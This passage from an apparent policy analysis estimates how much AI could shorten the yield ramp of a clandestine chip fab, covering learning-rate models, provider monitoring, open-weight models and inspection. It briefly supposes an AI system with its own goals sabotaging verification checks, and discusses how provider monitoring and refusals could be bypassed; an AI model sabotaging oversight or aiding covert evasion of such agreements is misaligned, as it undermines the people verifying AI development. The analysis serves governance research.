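where L0 is the share of dies that fail at the start, L(t) is the share that fail after t months, and λ is the learning rate. The average rate at the 350 nm node was 0.045 a month. Suppose a small fab learns at that rate, 95 per cent of its dies fail at first, and its owner needs half of them to work. The time required is ln(0.95/0.50)/0.045, or about 14 months, which is enough for roughly eight cycles of eight weeks.

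If AI doubled the learning rate, the fab would need about 7 months. If AI instead improved the first recipes so that only 70 per cent of dies failed at the start, it would need about 7.5 months. With both improvements, it would need less than 4 months. The table gives the same calculation for other targets.

| Yield the owner needs | Months without AI | Learning rate doubled | Starting loss of 70% | Both |
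|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.8 | 1.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 14.3 | 7.1 | 7.5 | 3.7 |
| 80% | 34.6 | 17.3 | 27.8 | 13.9 |

An owner with modest aims gains most from better first recipes, and current language models can probably help with these, at least for well-known steps. Faster learning matters most if the owner needs a high yield, but there is much less evidence that AI can speed it up.

The doubling of the learning rate is an assumption. Instant analysis would shorten each cycle from eight weeks to six, which would raise the rate by only a third. To double it, AI would also have to help engineers choose better experiments, so that each cycle removed about 12 per cent of the remaining loss instead of 8 per cent.

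Differences between companies can matter more than a doubling of the learning rate. In Leachman's survey, learning rates at 180 nm ranged from 0.021 to 0.128 a month, and none of the companies had a language model. Cutting loss from 95 to 50 per cent would take 31 months at the slowest rate and 5 months at the fastest.

Intel's recent yields provide a rough check on whether learning has become much faster since then. In November 2026, Shilov (2026), in *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer*, reported a yield of 70 per cent for Intel's most advanced process in production. 凤凰网's *英特尔CEO确认：Intel 18A良品率已提升至70% 符合全新制程爬坡阶段预期* (2026) adds that the chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said the yield was very poor when he took over in March 2025. If "very poor" meant 10 to 20 per cent, Intel's learning rate has been about 0.05 a month, close to the 350 nm average from the 1990s.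 This gives no sign that AI has transformed learning rates at established chipmakers, but the evidence is weak because the starting yield is a guess, Tan didn't say which kind of yield the 70 per cent refers to, and Intel's process is far harder than a 350 nm one.

Construction time limits the overall saving. If building the fab and installing the machines takes 18 months, the whole start-up takes about 32 months without AI and 22 with both improvements. AI would cut the learning time by almost three-quarters but the total by only about a third.

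### When the formula fails

The formula assumes steady progress, which a fab can't make if a single undiagnosed fault ruins every die. With a starting loss of 100 per cent and the average learning rate, it predicts that 4 per cent of dies will work after a month, but none will work until someone finds the fault.

A newcomer may have to fix several such faults before it reaches the 5 per cent yield at which the worked example starts. Suppose there are three, each hiding the next, and each takes two eight-week cycles to find and fix. The fab then spends 48 weeks without a working chip. An AI system that found each fault in one cycle would save 24 weeks, but each wrong diagnosis that the engineers acted on would add eight weeks. Test patterns and partial runs can shorten these cycles.

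The companies Leachman studied had already passed this stage when they started recording yields, so their learning rates can't be used to estimate how long it takes. A newcomer's inexperience would also matter most at this stage. The model therefore leaves out the period in which AI could save or waste the most time.

The formula also fails at high yields, though that would matter little to most secret fabs. The surveyed companies seemed unable to get losses on a 0.5 cm² die below 10 per cent, even with mature processes.

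### The case that AI erodes the barrier

Scher and Thiergart raise the most extreme possibility, that superintelligent AI might find new ways to make advanced chips that bypass the supply chain governments monitor. They describe a world in which decades of technical progress happen within months, and doubt that anyone can design verification methods today that would survive it. They don't estimate how likely this is. Their argument is also about inventing a new process, while a small fab could benefit from much weaker AI that helped it run an old one.

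For weaker systems, the case depends mostly on the pace of progress. Within a few years, models went from failing most of the deposition tasks that Yanguas-Gil reviews to passing nearly all of them, and Queen and Zou found that many published failures of language models no longer occur. Most forecasters have recently underestimated AI, especially in mathematics and software. An objection based on what today's models can't do may therefore be out of date before a fab is built.

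However, forecasters have sometimes overestimated how much AI helps with practical work. In the biology trial by Hong and colleagues, only about a fifth as many beginners with AI finished the central tasks as forecasters had predicted. Progress on tasks that a computer can check has been a poor guide to how much AI helps people in a laboratory, although the models in that trial are now more than a year old.

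AI agents can also work for long periods, and they often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A small fab could assign one to each machine to read its logs, compare every wafer with the last and record every failed experiment. Few human teams keep such thorough records. For a staff of thirty, this could make up for some of the missing specialists. Each batch of wafers would still take weeks, but the agents could meanwhile run simulations and search old data for faults that people had missed.

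Another argument is that much unwritten knowledge could be written down, as the studies of lasers and sapphire crystals found. An AI system could question an experienced recruit about each step and turn the answers into procedures for everyone else. It could also make better use of what companies have written. All the companies in Leachman's survey had guidelines for designing chips that were easier to manufacture, and they added to them as they learned. The guidelines were often long, and most of the companies felt that their designers followed them poorly. An AI system could check a design against every item, but this would help a newcomer only if it had the guidelines or had hired someone who remembered them.

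### The case that the barrier persists

Banad and Sharif give the most detailed argument that better AI won't be enough. Data from working processes are scarce, companies rarely share them, and they go out of date whenever a fab changes a part, a chamber or a supplier. Banad and Sharif think larger models trained on more data can't solve this, because a model that imitates past examples learns what recipes or chip layouts usually look like, not whether they will work. They warn of the same problem in inspection software, which companies train on artificial pictures of defects when real ones are scarce. It does well in tests, then fails when the process drifts and the real defects change.

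This argument is strong against a model that writes a recipe once and gets no measurements back, but weaker against an agent that receives measurements and corrects its recipe. The agent that Penkov and colleagues tested had incorrect records from its own laboratory and no private data from a chipmaker, yet it corrected its recipe after two films. The newcomer would still have to use up wafers finding out what established companies already know, including which fixes have failed. The disadvantage would be smaller at an old node, where more engineers have the knowledge and more of it is in print.

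A shortage of wafers limits an AI system as much as it limits a person. If detecting a five-point improvement in yield takes 126 wafers, an AI can't detect it with 20 by reasoning better about the results. It can help by choosing measurements that reveal more than a pass or fail, testing several changes at once and replacing some wafers with simulations. Lam Research's *How Virtual Twins and Machine Learning Optimize DRAM Yield* says that combining a simulated memory process with machine learning can find systematic faults with fewer experiments on wafers. However, Lam sells such software, and the simulation must first be calibrated to the real process. The shortage also matters less to an owner who would accept a 20 per cent yield and doesn't need to find the last few small improvements.

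Physical skill seems to be less of an obstacle in a fab than in a biology laboratory, except in maintenance. AI coaching might help with maintenance, but one careless repair can contaminate wafers for weeks.

Local faults are probably the hardest problem, because the data needed to diagnose them may not exist. In Leachman's example from memory circuits, engineers can often test a memory cell by cell and map the failures, which helps them recognise damage from particles. Other kinds of fault tend to disable a whole block of memory, leaving no map. An AI system with only the usual data would have the same bias towards blaming particles as the engineers did. It could suggest cutting open a chip or adding a sensor, as an expert often would, but it couldn't know the answer before someone made the measurement. This difficulty doesn't depend on any particular secret, and established fabs face it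 too. It slows a newcomer but doesn't necessarily stop it.

Terafab offers some evidence of what a rich newcomer thinks AI can replace. The project has excellent access to AI because Elon Musk's companies develop their own large models. Terafab still plans to license Intel's 14A process, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Az Intel és Elon Musk közös Terafabot épít* (2026). TSMC won't license its technology to the project but may help build and maintain the plant in return for some of its capacity. Musk is also gathering experienced staff, according to Liang's *Musk assembles Intel, SpaceX talent for Tesla wafer fab ambitions* (2026). But Terafab aims to make advanced chips in enormous numbers, and buying a process is the fastest way to start. Its choices don't show that a slower project using an older process would need to do the same.

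### Who would have access to the AI?

Companies that sell access to AI models can refuse requests, monitor usage and close accounts. These controls would be hard to apply to chipmaking, because a question about an uneven etch looks the same whether it comes from a student, a legal fab or a secret one. A provider would be more likely to notice a long series of questions covering an entire process flow, especially if the customer wasn't a known chipmaker.

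The notes to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggest that members could also stop countries outside the agreement from renting AI chips or using AI models over the internet. Scher and Thiergart think that, after a few years of research, current AI systems could probably be made to refuse to help anyone violate an international agreement, but that this might be extremely difficult for more capable systems. A system would also have to realise that the fab was secret, and the fab's staff would have no reason to tell it.

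None of these measures would work well against open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run on their own computers. The best open models are some months behind the best commercial ones. That delay matters little for a project that takes a year or more to build, because by the time the fab needs advice, open models may match what commercial models could do when construction began. The owner would need some AI chips to run such a model, but far fewer than to train one.

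Established fabs will probably gain more from AI than newcomers, because their instruments and automatic controls already give an AI system plenty of data. This would hurt a newcomer trying to sell chips, since its competitors would be improving too. A secret fab that supplies only its owner doesn't have to compete, so other fabs' progress would not stop it from reaching a working yield.

Inspectors could use AI too. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists ways to oversee chipmaking, including watching for new fab construction, controlling equipment and materials, and inspecting plants. AI could help analysts with all three by searching satellite images and sales records. Scher and Thiergart agree that AI could strengthen verification, but they add that some verification depends on hardware that is slow to replace, and that an AI system with its own goals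 might sabotage the checks.

The timing of these savings slightly favours inspectors, because AI would save a secret fab little time during construction and installation, when inspectors could notice building sites and equipment orders. It would save more time afterwards, so inspectors who missed the construction would have fewer months to find the fab before it made useful chips.

### An old process for small chips, or an advanced one for AI

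The worked example used a 0.5 cm² die, but a secret fab might need a much smaller or larger one. To compare products, Leachman assumed that systematic and random causes contributed equally to yield loss. With the same assumption and the Poisson model, the example gives these yields for other die sizes.

| Time since the example began | Small controller (0.05 cm²) | Medium-sized die (0.5 cm²) | Large AI processor (8 cm²) |
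|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 41% | 5% | practically 0 |
| 14 months | 72% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 35 months | 89% | 80% | 14% |

The small controller has a usable yield from the start, so faster learning would hardly matter to an owner who wanted only controllers. AI could help that owner mainly by shortening the time to the first working chips, which the formula doesn't cover. However, a beginner's early losses may be almost entirely systematic, in which case the controllers' starting yield would also be close to 5 per cent and faster learning would help the owner more.

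AI could in theory save much more time on the large processor. If it both raised the starting yield and doubled the learning rate, the fab would reach the table's last row in about 14 months instead of 35. Clustered defects or spare cores would make the large die easier to produce with or without AI.

These figures are too optimistic for a modern AI processor, because they apply a learning rate from an old node to a far harder process. Cycles also take longer on the newer process. With two weeks for analysis in each cycle, a 180 nm fab could complete seven to nine cycles in a year, while a 7 nm fab without EUV would complete fewer than four. AI would therefore have fewer results to work from, even though the harder process requires more learning.

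An AI processor also needs stacked high-bandwidth memory and a package that connects the memory to the logic die. Koopmanschap and Barten write that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this memory, although CXMT has begun to produce an older version. They also say that no other company can match TSMC's scale and yield in packaging. A secret project would have to obtain these parts elsewhere or learn to make them, and each has its own machines, faults and learning cycles. Even if the project tested the logic dies and memory stacks before assembly, it would lose half of the good ones if half of the packages failed.

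AI advice would not provide the EUV machines that the most advanced processes need, either. An owner could try to avoid these obstacles by making AI processors with an old process and ordinary memory, but would then need many more chips and much more electricity for the same computing power. AI therefore seems likely to shorten the start-up most where the machines are already available and the process is well known, but a secret fab of that kind would make the chips least useful for training advanced AI.
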